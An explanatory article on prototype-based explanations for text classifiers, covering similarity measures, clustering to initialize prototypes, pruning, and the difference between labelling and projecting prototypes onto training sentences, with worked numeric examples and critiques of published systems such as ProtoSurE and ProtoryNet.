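# Prototype-based explanations for text classifiers: representing each prototype by its nearest training sentence

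## How does a text classifier explain a decision by comparing sentences with prototypes?

A prototype-based text classifier assigns a text to a category, such as "positive" or "negative" for a hotel review, by comparing its sentences with a small set of learned reference points called prototypes. Each prototype is a list of numbers that people can't interpret, so designers pair it with a real sentence, usually the training sentence whose numbers are closest. They show this sentence to explain the decision. For a positive review, the explanation is that part of the review resembles the training sentence, and that this resemblance counts towards "positive".

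Most neural networks for text output only a label, so anyone who wants a reason has to apply a separate tool afterwards, such as one that scores each word by its apparent influence. Researchers call such explanations post-hoc. A prototype classifier compares the sentence with its prototypes first and derives the label from that comparison, so the same comparison can be used to explain the label.

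### Sentences as points in a space

The comparison starts with an encoder, a neural network that converts a sentence of any length into a vector with a fixed number of coordinates. This vector, called a sentence embedding, is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, where sentences the encoder treats as similar lie close together. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, trained an encoder specifically for this kind of comparison. BERT, the language model they started from, took both sentences of a pair as one input, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million runs and about 65 hours. Embedding each sentence once and comparing the vectors cut this to about five seconds. A prototype classifier depends on the same method because it has to compare every incoming sentence with every prototype.

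Two measures of closeness recur in this literature. Cosine similarity looks at the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. It is 0 for identical vectors and has no upper limit. The two measures can rank pairs differently because cosine similarity ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 5 units apart, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and are only about 1.4 units apart. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so both measures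 give the same ranking of neighbours.

The documentation of Sentence Transformers, a software library for these encoders, compares "The weather is lovely today" with two other sentences, using vectors of 384 numbers. "It's so sunny outside!" scores 0.67, though it shares no content word with the first sentence, and "He drove to the stadium" scores 0.10. Two sentences can score high without making the same claim, because shared subject matter alone can raise the score considerably. In the library's *Quickstart*, a question about which planet people call the Red Planet scores 0.61 against a sentence on the colour of Mars and 0.44 against one on the size of Jupiter.

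### From similarities to a class score

The part of the model that holds the prototypes is the prototype layer. For each input sentence it outputs one similarity per prototype. A linear layer then converts those similarities into a score for each class, by multiplying each similarity by a class weight (a number learned in training) and adding up the products. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the sentence embeddings and p₁, p₂ and so on the prototypes, the score of class c, leaving aside any constant term, is

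score(c) = Σᵢ Σₖ w(c, k) · cos(hᵢ, pₖ)

where w(c, k) is the weight of prototype k for class c. The class with the highest score wins.

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) illustrate the calculation in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* with a three-sentence hotel review and a system they call ProtoSurE. The guest praises the spotless room and comfortable bed, then the front-desk staff, and then expresses mixed feelings about breakfast.

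| Sentence | Best-matching prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Front-desk staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The contributions add up to 2.02 for "positive" (2.03 without the intermediate rounding) and 0.45 for "negative", so the classifier predicts "positive". This kind of explanation is appealing because a reader can check every multiplication and see that the room contributed about twice as much to the prediction as the breakfast.

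But the table is incomplete, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Each sentence also has a nonzero similarity to the other prototypes, and their figure shows only the largest contributor per sentence. The smallest model they tried had ten prototypes, so three sentences would give thirty products, of which the figure would show three. With a hundred prototypes, it would show three out of three hundred. The three terms sum to the class score only if all the other products are zero or cancel out, and a reader cannot tell from the figure how large the remainder is.

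The numbers seem to have been chosen for illustration rather than produced by a trained model. A case study later in the same paper has the same three similarities (0.92, 0.88 and 0.75) for a review whose second and third sentences are worded differently. The preprint (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025, in *Learning to Explain*) also gives the negative score as 0.61 in the figure's caption but 0.45 in the text. These problems don't affect the arithmetic, but the example isn't evidence of how well real matches work.

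In the preprint's breakfast sentence, the guest complains of "only a few cold pastries" and then calls the coffee excellent. The sentence matches a prototype that Wei and colleagues describe as being about positive breakfast reviews, and all of it counts in favour of the hotel. The match may rest on the topic, the praise for the coffee, or both, and a single similarity score is not enough to tell which.

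### From images to sentences

The idea predates these networks and comes from case-based reasoning, a classical approach in artificial intelligence in which a program settles a new case by finding similar past ones, much as a doctor recalls earlier patients. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built this into a neural network for images. They objected that with post-hoc methods, one can easily produce several conflicting but convincing explanations of the same decision, none of them correct. Their own network computed the squared distance from an encoded image to each of 15 prototypes and based its prediction on weighted sums of those distances. Two additional terms in the training objective kept each prototype near some training image, and each training image near some prototype. On handwritten digits, an easy task, the network reached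 99.22% accuracy on the test set, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity.

Li and colleagues made prototypes visible with a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when the training data are natural photographs, and they dropped it. Their model, ProtoPNet, compares patches of an image with prototypes, each of which is the vector of an actual training patch. In their main example, the head of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Scores can exceed 1 because ProtoPNet uses a logarithmic similarity. Class weights then turn the scores into a prediction, as in the hotel example.

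*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu, Qu and Ren, 2019) extended the prototype approach to text with a model called ProSeNet. An encoder turns the whole text into a single vector, and the prototype layer converts the vector's Euclidean distance d from each prototype into a similarity of exp(−d²), which falls from 1 at distance zero towards 0 as the distance grows. The class weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. In one example, the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" has a similarity of 0.69 to the prototype "good food but worst service", which has a weight of 2.1 for "negative", and 0.30 to "service is really slow", which has a weight of 1.1. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives contributions of 1.45 and 0.33.

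This works well for an eight-word review. In *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) point out that the ProSeNet paper tested the method only on texts shorter than 25 words, and they describe what happens with longer texts. A ten-sentence restaurant review may mention a long wait, praise the food, complain about a rude waiter and conclude that the evening was not worth the money. Its nearest prototype would be another long review with several judgements, and a reader could hardly tell which of them made the two reviews alike. Their model, ProtoryNet (published in final form as Hong, Wang and Baek, 2023, *ProtoryNet*), therefore compares one sentence at a time with the prototypes. It keeps only the best match for each sentence, the "active" prototype, and sets the other similarities to zero, which lowers accuracy by roughly one percentage point.

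Their results give some support to comparing sentences. On texts of 25 words or more, a version of ProtoryNet with an unmodified encoder beat ProSeNet on five of six review datasets, by 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points, and lost by five points on the sixth, Rotten Tomatoes. On shorter texts, ProSeNet was ahead on three datasets, level on two and behind on one. This pattern fits the argument about length, but the models differ in how they combine similarities as well as in what they compare. ProSeNet adds up weighted similarities, while ProtoryNet feeds them in sequence to a recurrent network (which processes inputs in order and carries information forward), so ProtoryNet can detect that a review starts well and ends badly.

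ProtoryNet's recurrent network can take the order of sentences into account, but it does not calculate a separate contribution for each sentence. To give each prototype a number, Hong and colleagues run it alone through the trained model and record the resulting sentiment score. ProtoSurE compares sentences with prototypes, as ProtoryNet does, but adds up their contributions, as ProSeNet does. Each contribution is therefore easy to list, and the order of the sentences does not affect the total.

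The argument against whole documents also applies, on a smaller scale, to sentences such as the one about pastries and coffee. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) therefore works with parts of sentences, using hotel reviews in which annotators labelled each part separately and could give it more than one label. Sentences are still the natural unit for explanations meant for people, since a fragment often makes little sense out of context. *Language Model Meets Prototypes* (Wen, 2025) changes the comparison method, replacing cosine similarity with a learned measure of relatedness.

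### What the explanation is about

ProSeNet and ProtoryNet classify texts themselves and use their prototypes to produce the label. ProtoSurE, by contrast, is a surrogate, an interpretable model that Wei and colleagues train to reproduce the predictions of a separate large language model. They then present the surrogate's prototypes as an explanation of the language model's decisions. The 2.02 in the hotel example is a score inside the surrogate, and the example doesn't show that the language model computed anything resembling a similarity to "Cleanliness".

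A surrogate's agreement with its target, meaning the share of inputs on which both predict the same class, is easy to measure, but two models can reach the same label in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that much evaluation in the field relies on the assumption, often unstated, that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning.

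Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations, and most of the later evidence depends on this distinction. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that a judge takes for the true basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They argue that when designers describe a model as inherently interpretable, that claim needs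 the same testing as a post-hoc method. Researchers have not settled how to do this testing. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

When a classifier itself uses prototypes, the similarities and class weights in its explanation are faithful by construction, because they are the numbers that produced the predicted class. If the explanation lists all of them, anyone can redo the sum. The sentence shown beside each prototype is not guaranteed to be faithful, because it plays no part in the calculation. ProtoSurE, for example, takes its initial prototypes from the centres of clusters of training sentences, where usually no real sentence lies, and shows the nearest training sentence for each prototype. Replacing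 the sentence shown for "Cleanliness" with one about parking would not change any prediction.

The training sentence shown for a prototype can be much less similar to a new sentence than the prototype itself is. Suppose a prototype points due east, its nearest training sentence points 30 degrees north of east, and a new sentence points 30 degrees south of east. The new sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the prototype, a strong match, but only 0.50 to the training sentence. The classifier uses the similarity to the prototype, while a person reading the explanation compares the new sentence with the training sentence.

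The design creates this gap between a vector and a readable sentence, and researchers have tried to close it in several ways. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) argues that people cannot view a vector as a whole, and instead learns prototypes as images that depict a document's layout. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) builds prototypes into a language model and uses a second language model to write a short name for each, based partly on the nearest training passages. The paper offers these names only as summaries of surface behaviour. ProtoPNet, ProSeNet and ProtoryNet move the prototype onto the sentence or image patch, a step known as projection. The displayed example is then the prototype itself, at least until training moves the vector again, but projection also changes the numbers the classifier uses.

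## How does clustering produce the starting prototypes, and how many are needed?

A prototype classifier needs initial prototypes before training begins, and designers usually take them from the training data. They split the training texts into sentences, embed each sentence, group nearby embeddings into clusters, and take one prototype from each cluster. The designer chooses the number of clusters, K.

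### Splitting and embedding

ProtoSurE and ProtoryNet both split text at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. Taken literally, this rule splits "Breakfast cost 9.50 each" into "Breakfast cost 9" and "50 each", and both fragments are then clustered as sentences. In the preprint, Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes each sentence makes sense on its own, which may not be true of fragmented or highly technical text. Fragments do become prototypes, as in the user survey material from Hong and colleagues, which shows a ProtoryNet prototype consisting only of "but eh".

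The encoder determines which sentences count as neighbours, so it also limits what the clusters can capture. Wei and colleagues trained ProtoSurE with five encoders and measured its agreement with four language models on three datasets. Average agreement ranged from 88.8% with Sentence-BERT to 89.5% with GTE, and the researchers conclude that the choice of encoder hardly matters.

Individual cases vary more than those averages suggest. In the full results of the preprint by Wei and colleagues, Sentence-BERT is four points behind GTE (86.7% against 90.7%) when the surrogate imitates Llama-3.2-3B on hotel reviews, but half a point ahead when it imitates Mistral-7B on encyclopedia entries. The choice of encoder can matter more on other tasks. In *ProtoSiTex*, which labels parts of hotel reviews by aspect, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) is 87.2 with RoBERTa-Large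 and 76.8 with Qwen3-4B. The same two encoders are almost level on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. All these figures measure predictions, so they don't show whether a different encoder would produce clusters that people find easier to recognise.

### k-means

The most common clustering method is k-means. It looks for K clusters C₁ to C_K, with centres μ₁ to μ_K, that make the following sum as small as possible:

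J = Σⱼ Σ_{x in Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

J is the total squared Euclidean distance from each embedding x to the centre of its cluster. The algorithm starts from K provisional centres and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign every embedding to its nearest centre.
2. Move every centre to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it.

The mean of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so the second step never increases J. The first step never increases it either. The algorithm stops when no embedding changes cluster. The resulting grouping may not be the best one, so software often runs the algorithm from several starts and keeps the result with the lowest J.

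An invented example with six sentences shows the steps. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but here each embedding is a two-dimensional vector of length 1, so its angle fully describes it.

| Sentence | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| "The room was spotless" | 10° | (0.985, 0.174) |
| "Very clean bathroom" | 20° | (0.940, 0.342) |
| "The room was clean but tiny" | 45° | (0.707, 0.707) |
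| First service sentence | 100° | (−0.174, 0.985) |
| Second service sentence | 110° | (−0.342, 0.940) |
| Third service sentence | 135° | (−0.707, 0.707) |

Suppose K is 2 and the provisional centres are the sentences at 10 and 45 degrees. In the first round, "Very clean bathroom" joins "The room was spotless", and all three service sentences join "The room was clean but tiny", because they are closer to 45 degrees than to 10. The means of these two groups lie at 15 and about 99 degrees, and J is 1.16. Now "The room was clean but tiny" is closer to the first centre, so it moves to the first group. The new means are (0.877, 0.408), at about 25 degrees, and (−0.408, 0.877), at about 115 degrees. No sentence changes group after that, and J has fallen to 0.39.

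The two final means are the centroids, and ProtoSurE would use them as its first prototypes. Neither is the embedding of a sentence. The room centroid lies inside the circle where all the sentences lie, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, here 0.967 long. Its nearest sentence is "Very clean bathroom", 5 degrees away, so a reader would see that sentence.

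### k-medoids

ProtoryNet instead starts from k-medoids, which requires each cluster's centre to be one of its members. This centre, called the medoid, is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. K-medoids minimises the total distance from each embedding to the medoid of its cluster. In the room cluster, the distances from the 20-degree sentence to the other two total 0.61, compared with 0.78 for the 10-degree sentence and 1.03 for the 45-degree one. The 20-degree sentence, "Very clean bathroom", is therefore the medoid, and the prototype starts at exactly 20 degrees.

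Both methods lead to the same displayed sentence here, but they use different vectors to find it. An outlier also affects those vectors differently. If "The room was clean but tiny" moved from 45 to 60 degrees, the centroid would move from 25 to about 30 degrees, while the medoid would stay at 20.

Starting from readable prototypes takes more computation. A mean takes one pass through the cluster, whereas an exact medoid requires the distance between every pair of members. Hong and colleagues trained on about 495,000 Yelp reviews with 200 prototypes. Even with one sentence per review and clusters of equal size, one round would require about 100 million distances to assign the sentences and another 600 million to find the medoids. With ten sentences per review, it would require about 1 billion and 61 billion. Implementations can reduce this by sampling or approximating.

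### When clustering and classification use different measures

k-means works with squared Euclidean distance, but ProtoSurE's classifier uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. If the embeddings differ in length, k-means can put two vectors that point in the same direction into different clusters. Some of the K prototypes may then differ mainly in length, which makes no difference to the classifier.

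The usual remedy is to normalise the embeddings, scaling each to length 1, before clustering. Wei and colleagues do not mention this step in their description of ProtoSurE. The classifier's sentence embeddings, which are weighted averages of word-level vectors, do not generally have length 1.

Normalising the sentences removes most of the disagreement but not all of it, because the centroids still differ in length. For a sentence x of length 1,

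‖x − μ‖² = 1 + ‖μ‖² − 2‖μ‖ cos(x, μ)

For a single centroid, the sentence with the smallest distance also has the highest cosine, so both measures select the same sentence to display. They can disagree, however, about which of two centroids is closer to a sentence. For example, a tight cluster might have a centroid of length 1 at 0 degrees and a loose cluster one of length 0.6 at 90 degrees. A sentence at 44 degrees has the higher cosine with the tight cluster (0.72 against 0.69) but the smaller squared distance to the loose one (0.53 against 0.56). This affects only borderline sentences, and the spherical variant of k-means avoids it by rescaling the centroids after every round.

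### Clusters follow the subject, not necessarily the label

Neither k-means nor k-medoids uses the class labels. Both group sentences with similar encodings, which often share a subject. "Filthy bathroom" might well fall into the room cluster next to "Very clean bathroom". A prototype at the centre of that cluster would respond to bathrooms in general, so it would be of little help in deciding whether a review is positive. This matters more for judging sentiment than for sorting encyclopedia entries into people, animals, buildings and natural places, where subject and class largely coincide.

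One solution is to cluster each class separately, as *MD-ProTector* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does to detect whether a person or a language model wrote a text. It runs k-means once on the human-written training texts and once on the machine-written ones, then normalises the centroids to get eight starting prototypes per class. Training then adjusts the prototypes together with the encoder. The system assigns a new text to the class of its most similar prototype.

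In the six-sentence example, suppose "The room was clean but tiny" comes from a negative review and the other two room sentences come from positive ones. Clustering each class separately would then replace the mixed room prototype at 25 degrees with a positive one at 15 and a negative one at 45.

Subject matter still shapes the clusters within a class. After training, four of the eight human prototypes in Han and colleagues' system each got 93% to 99% of their texts from a single source. The source was Yelp reviews for two of them, answers from a question forum for another, and passages from a reading-comprehension dataset for the fourth.

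The approach is also harder to apply to sentences than to whole texts. Usually only the whole review has a label, so a complaint about breakfast in a positive review would be clustered as a positive sentence. *ProtoSiTex* avoids this by having a language model label each part of a sentence.

It also makes clustering part of training. Each pass through the data has 10 clustering steps, which adjust the prototypes with the classifier frozen, and 100 classification steps, which adjust the classifier with the prototypes frozen. The clustering steps push prototypes closer to parts of sentences and further from one another. They also include a small penalty for wrong labels, so the clusters can shift towards distinctions that matter for the task. Training everything at once gave worse predictions.

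### Does the starting point matter?

Hong and colleagues say that starting from medoids makes training converge faster, but they report no comparison with other starting points. Wei and colleagues tested the effects of ProtoSurE's encoder, word-level weights and prototype updates, but not of its starting points. Comparisons of starting points in two other systems gave opposite results.

Han and colleagues got better results by starting the prototypes with k-means than by starting them at random. Their main measure averages the share of human-written texts that the detector recognises as human and the share of machine-written texts that it recognises as machine-made. It was 95.14% with a k-means start and 94.50% with a random one. The gap is small but larger than the usual variation between runs, as three repetitions of the full model differed by only about 0.1 points. A detector with one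 prototype per class also scored 94.50%, so eight prototypes with a random start did no better than one.

In *ProtoSiTex*, a random start beat k-means on all three measures for hotel reviews. It also beat Kaiming and Xavier, two standard schemes that draw random numbers at a scale set by the layer's size. *ProtoSiTex* suggests that random prototypes are more varied initially and so less likely to settle too early, but no experiment tests this. A system with its own clustering phase may also have less need of a clustered start, which would be another explanation. The two systems also differ in task, size of text unit and training objective, so their results don't show which start would suit ProtoSurE or ProtoryNet.

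Training can also erase the differences in style that clustering finds if the objective has no term to give each prototype a distinct role. Han and colleagues measured 21 features of writing style, such as sentence length and the use of quotations, and tested how much knowing which prototype a text matched reduced the error in predicting them. For machine-written texts, k-means clusters of frozen embeddings reduced the error by 12% to 13%. In a detector that started from k-means and then trained, the reduction was only 0.6% without such a term and 20% with one.

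These comparisons all concern accuracy or style, and none measured whether people find the sentences from one kind of initialization more informative than those from another.

### Why clustering cannot choose the number

The k-means objective J can't determine the number of clusters K by itself, because J keeps falling as K rises. For the six sentences, the lowest possible J is 3.19 with one cluster, 0.39 with two, 0.21 with three and 0.03 with four. With six clusters it is 0, since every sentence is then its own centroid. The large drop from one to two suggests that two clusters are sensible here. Real embeddings seldom show such a clear break, so designers try several values of K and check how the classifier behaves with each.

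ProtoryNet starts with more prototypes than it needs, then prunes (removes) the surplus. Because only one prototype is active per sentence, Hong and colleagues could count how often the model used each one. They started with 200 prototypes on Amazon reviews, and 92 of them were never the best match for any sentence in the validation set (data held back from training to guide choices such as how many prototypes to keep). Of the remaining 108, one was active for more than 40% of sentences, while the least-used was active for fewer than one in 10,000.

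They then deleted every prototype that was active for less than 0.5% of sentences, froze the encoder and the surviving prototypes, and retrained the rest of the model. This removed 186 of the 200, and accuracy remained at 91.8%. Starting with 100 or 400 prototypes gave similar curves, flat at first and then falling once pruning went too far. The smallest sets that matched the accuracy of the full 200 were as follows:

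| Dataset | Prototypes left |
|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 8 |
| Amazon reviews | 14 |
| Yelp reviews | 15 |
| Steam game reviews | 17 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 23 |

Hong and colleagues suspect that their training objective creates much of the surplus. It includes a diversity term that keeps prototypes a minimum distance apart, so once a few prototypes cover the sentences, the term may push the others into regions where they match nothing. If so, the 92 idle prototypes reflect the training method as well as the simplicity of the task. In Han and colleagues' detector, by contrast, all 16 prototypes remained in use, and even the least used applied to 71 of 7,200 test texts.

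The counts in the table may be slightly too low. Hong and colleagues held constant the accuracy reported in their main results, so they seem to have chosen the smallest adequate set of prototypes using the same data on which they report its accuracy. The Amazon test set has 6,000 reviews, too few to reliably detect an accuracy loss of less than about half a percentage point.

All six pruned models also had encoders that kept learning during training. Hong and colleagues point out that such an encoder can move sentences towards the available prototypes, so a few are enough. A frozen encoder leaves the sentences where they are, and some will be far from every prototype if there are only a few. On hotel reviews, the frozen version needed a larger K to reach its best accuracy. The figures of 7 to 23 are therefore a poor guide for a system that clusters fixed embeddings.

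### What a short list costs the reader

The main argument for pruning is that people can read 15 prototypes in a minute. But every new sentence then has to match one of those 15, however poor the fit. In Hong and colleagues' pruned Yelp model, "But the service was TERRIBLE", "Average at best" and "Food was ok but not good" all match the prototype "Food was terrible". A review that calls a restaurant "pricey but well worth it" matches a prototype in which a customer threatens to take that kind of money somewhere with better service.

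The first three matches have roughly the right sentiment, which is what the model needs to classify the review. They are weak explanations, though, because they pair service with food and a lukewarm opinion with a harsh one. The accuracy figures show how many prototypes the classifier needs, but they don't measure how closely the displayed sentences resemble the input, and a close resemblance may require more prototypes.

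Adding prototypes does not always improve predictions. Han and colleagues tried between 1 and 32 per class and got the best result with 8. With 16 or 32, the results were about the same as with a single prototype or slightly worse. *ProtoSiTex* considered between 4 and 64 in total, and performance on hotel reviews rose at first and then fell as the prototypes became redundant.

### Twenty prototypes or four thousand?

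The two versions of the ProtoSurE paper differ on how many prototypes are needed. In the preprint, Wei and colleagues measured agreement with the language model using 10, 20, 40 and 100 prototypes. For Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews, agreement rose from 96.7% with 10 prototypes to 98.0% with 40, but only to 98.2% with 100. On encyclopedia entries it peaked at 20, while on consumer complaints it was still rising at 100. They recommend 20 to 40 prototypes to balance performance and readability.

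In the conference version, Wei and colleagues tested up to 4,000 prototypes and measured faithfulness, mostly by removing the sentences that the explanation ranks as most important and checking how the language model's output changes. Most of the faithfulness scores improved as the number of prototypes, K, increased, though some improved mainly up to 1,000. They conclude that more prototypes make the explanation more faithful by capturing finer concepts. The evidence comes from one language model and two datasets.

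The formula for the class score casts doubt on that explanation. Write ĥ and p̂ₖ for a sentence embedding and a prototype scaled to length 1. Cosine similarity is then simply the product ĥ · p̂ₖ, and the contribution of one sentence to class c becomes

Σₖ w(c, k) (ĥ · p̂ₖ) = ĥ · v_c, where v_c = Σₖ w(c, k) p̂ₖ

In ProtoSurE with a linear final layer, the prototypes combine into a single vector v_c for each class, however many there are. If training can move the prototypes, a task with four classes needs only four of them to produce any four such vectors. A model with 10 prototypes can therefore represent every decision rule that a model with 4,000 can, which is consistent with agreement levelling off early. If the prototypes stay fixed, adding more widens the range of possible v_c, but only until there are as many prototypes as coordinates in an embedding, typically several hundred. This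 argument does not apply to ProtoryNet or MD-ProTector, because they keep only the best match.

In the six-sentence example, the two centroids, at about 25 and 115 degrees, happen to be at right angles. If the designer adds a third prototype at 45 degrees, for "The room was clean but tiny", with a weight of 1, the scores are exactly the same as if the designer had instead added 0.94 to the weight of the room prototype and 0.34 to that of the service prototype. The two models would give every input the same score, but explanations from the first would use the sentence about the small, clean room, while those from the second would use the sentences about a clean bathroom and service.

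If an explanation ranks sentences by their total contribution, the ranking depends only on the vectors v_c, so finer concepts can't improve it. A larger K may still help training find better vectors. If the ranking instead uses the strongest prototype for each sentence, K would matter directly. Wei and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### When prototypes become a copy of the training set

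Four thousand is also large relative to the data. Wei and colleagues collected 2,000 texts for each combination of dataset and language model, and their experiments on training size used at most 1,024. They don't report the number of sentences. The hotel reviews in *ProtoSiTex* average nine sentences, and encyclopedia summaries are often much shorter, so three to nine sentences per text is a reasonable range.

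| Training texts | Sentences per text | Total sentences | Sentences per prototype, K = 20 | Sentences per prototype, K = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3 | 3,072 | 154 | fewer than 1 |
| 1,024 | 9 | 9,216 | 461 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 | 300 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 18,000 | 900 | 4.5 |

Each prototype summarises hundreds of sentences when there are 20 prototypes, but would stand for a handful at most if there were 4,000. In the first row, k-means could not form 4,000 non-empty clusters. The final layer would have 16,000 class weights in a four-class task, which is several for every training text.

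At the extreme, every training sentence is its own prototype. ProtoryNet would then look up the closest training sentence for each new one, which is nearest-neighbour search, a much older method that needs no clustering. ProtoSurE would instead add up similarities to all the stored sentences, so its decision would rest on thousands of small contributions.

K has no exact cutoff, but a practical test is whether someone could read all the prototypes. Doing so lets a designer spot one like "but eh" before the model goes into use. At ten seconds per sentence, 20 prototypes take a little over three minutes to read, and 4,000 take eleven hours.

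## How is a prototype linked to a real training sentence?

The most direct way to link a prototype to a readable sentence is to initialize it at the embedding of a training sentence. ProtoryNet does this with medoids, so in the six-sentence example its room prototype starts at exactly 20 degrees, the position of "Very clean bathroom". The two match exactly only until training changes the prototype or the encoder. A prototype initialized at a centroid, as in ProtoSurE, usually doesn't match any training sentence exactly, even before training.

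Suppose training moves the room prototype from the centroid, at 25 degrees, to 33 degrees because this improves the predictions. Its nearest sentence was "Very clean bathroom", at 20 degrees, which is now 13 degrees away. "The room was clean but tiny", at 45 degrees, is now nearest, at a distance of 12 degrees. The switch happens at 32.5 degrees, halfway between the two sentences. A tiny movement across that point changes the explanation from a compliment to a mixed opinion but barely changes the classifier's scores.

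### Labelling: show the sentence, keep the vector

Labelling means finding the training sentence closest to the prototype and displaying it, without changing the prototype's vector. With cosine similarity, the sentence shown for prototype k is

s*(k) = argmaxₛ cos(e(s), pₖ)

where e(s) is the embedding of sentence s, and argmax picks the sentence with the highest similarity. ProtoSurE links its prototypes to sentences in this way. Labelling can't change a prediction, and designers can redo it at any time. It guarantees that no other training sentence is closer to the prototype, but the closest one may still be far away.

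For example, a new sentence at 15 degrees has a similarity of 0.951 to the prototype at 33 degrees, and the classifier uses this number. The new sentence's similarity to the displayed sentence at 45 degrees is only 0.866.

The size of this gap has a limit. If the prototype is at an angle θ from the input and α from the displayed sentence, the similarity between the input and the sentence lies between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ − α), provided θ + α is at most 180 degrees. In the example, the range is 0.866 to 0.995, so the input at 15 degrees is the worst case. If the input and the displayed sentence each have a similarity of 0.9 to the prototype, the similarity between them can be as low as 0.62. Designers could show how similar each prototype is to its own sentence, so that readers can judge how far to trust the label.

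Das and colleagues (2022) also keep the learned vectors unchanged in *ProtoTEx*. Each prototype is a tensor (an array of numbers), and the explanation shows the training examples nearest to it. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) note in *Proto-lm* that ProtoTEx has a single negative prototype for two-class tasks. The examples nearest to that prototype therefore have to represent the whole negative class.

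The name of a step does not always show whether it changes the prototype's vector. Xie and colleagues call their step projection, but read literally, their equation describes labelling, because it assigns the "text of" a prototype rather than a new vector.

### Projection: move the prototype onto the sentence

Projection also starts by finding the nearest training sentence, but then replaces the prototype with that sentence's embedding:

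pₖ ← e(s*), where s* = argminₛ ‖e(s) − pₖ‖

In the example, projection moves the room prototype from 33 to 45 degrees, so the input at 15 degrees now has a similarity of 0.866 to both the prototype and the displayed sentence. The sentence now represents the prototype accurately, but moving the prototype also changes the classifier that training produced.

In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues therefore follow projection with another round of training. They first train the encoder and the prototypes with the class weights frozen, then project each prototype onto the nearest image patch of its own class, and finally refit the class weights with everything else frozen. They can repeat this cycle. *This looks like what?* (2025), a paper on the challenges facing such models, still introduces the field through these three steps.

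Refitting the weights can undo only part of the change. Suppose the room prototype has a weight of 1 for some class, and the designer raises the weight by 9.8% after projection to restore the contribution of the input at 15 degrees.

| Input | Contribution before projection | After projection | After raising the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.951 | 0.866 | 0.951 |
| 45° | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.098 |
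| 75° | 0.743 | 0.866 | 0.951 |

The first input's contribution returns to its old value, but the input at 75 degrees now contributes much more than before. No single weight can restore all three contributions. Other prototypes may compensate for some of the difference, depending on where they lie.

### When do predictions survive projection?

A change in similarity matters most for inputs close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose a classifier labels each sentence "room" or "service" according to which of two prototypes it is more similar to. The room prototype is at 33 degrees and the service prototype at 115. A sentence at 76 degrees has a similarity of 0.731 to the room prototype and 0.777 to the service prototype, so the classifier chooses "service". Projection moves the prototypes to 45 and 110 degrees, which changes the similarities to 0.857 and 0.829, and the classifier now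 chooses "room" for the same sentence.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a change cannot occur for images that ProtoPNet classified correctly before projection. One condition is that projection moves each prototype only a small distance compared with how far the prototype was from the closest patch of the image.

A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the exact limits. A prototype of the correct class may move by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from the closest patch, and that distance may not exceed √(1 − δ). Prototypes of the other classes have a similar limit, which never exceeds about a fifth of the distance. With δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by about 22% of the distance, and a prototype of another class by about 18% of it minus a small constant. The closest patch must also remain the closest after projection.

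If these conditions hold and each class has m prototypes, the score of the correct class can fall by at most

Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of any other class can rise by at most the same amount. A lead of 2Δ over the runner-up is therefore enough to keep the prediction. With the ten prototypes per class that Chen and colleagues used, and natural logarithms, the required lead is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, depending on δ. That is about 1.4 to 1.6 points per prototype. For comparison, the sparrow's head in their main example scored 2.5 points higher against the prototype of its own species than against that of the Brewer's sparrow.

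The bound is loose for small movements. As δ approaches 0, the permitted movement and the resulting change in the scores both shrink to 0, but the required lead stays close to 13.9 points. Many predictions therefore stay the same even though the theorem cannot guarantee that they will.

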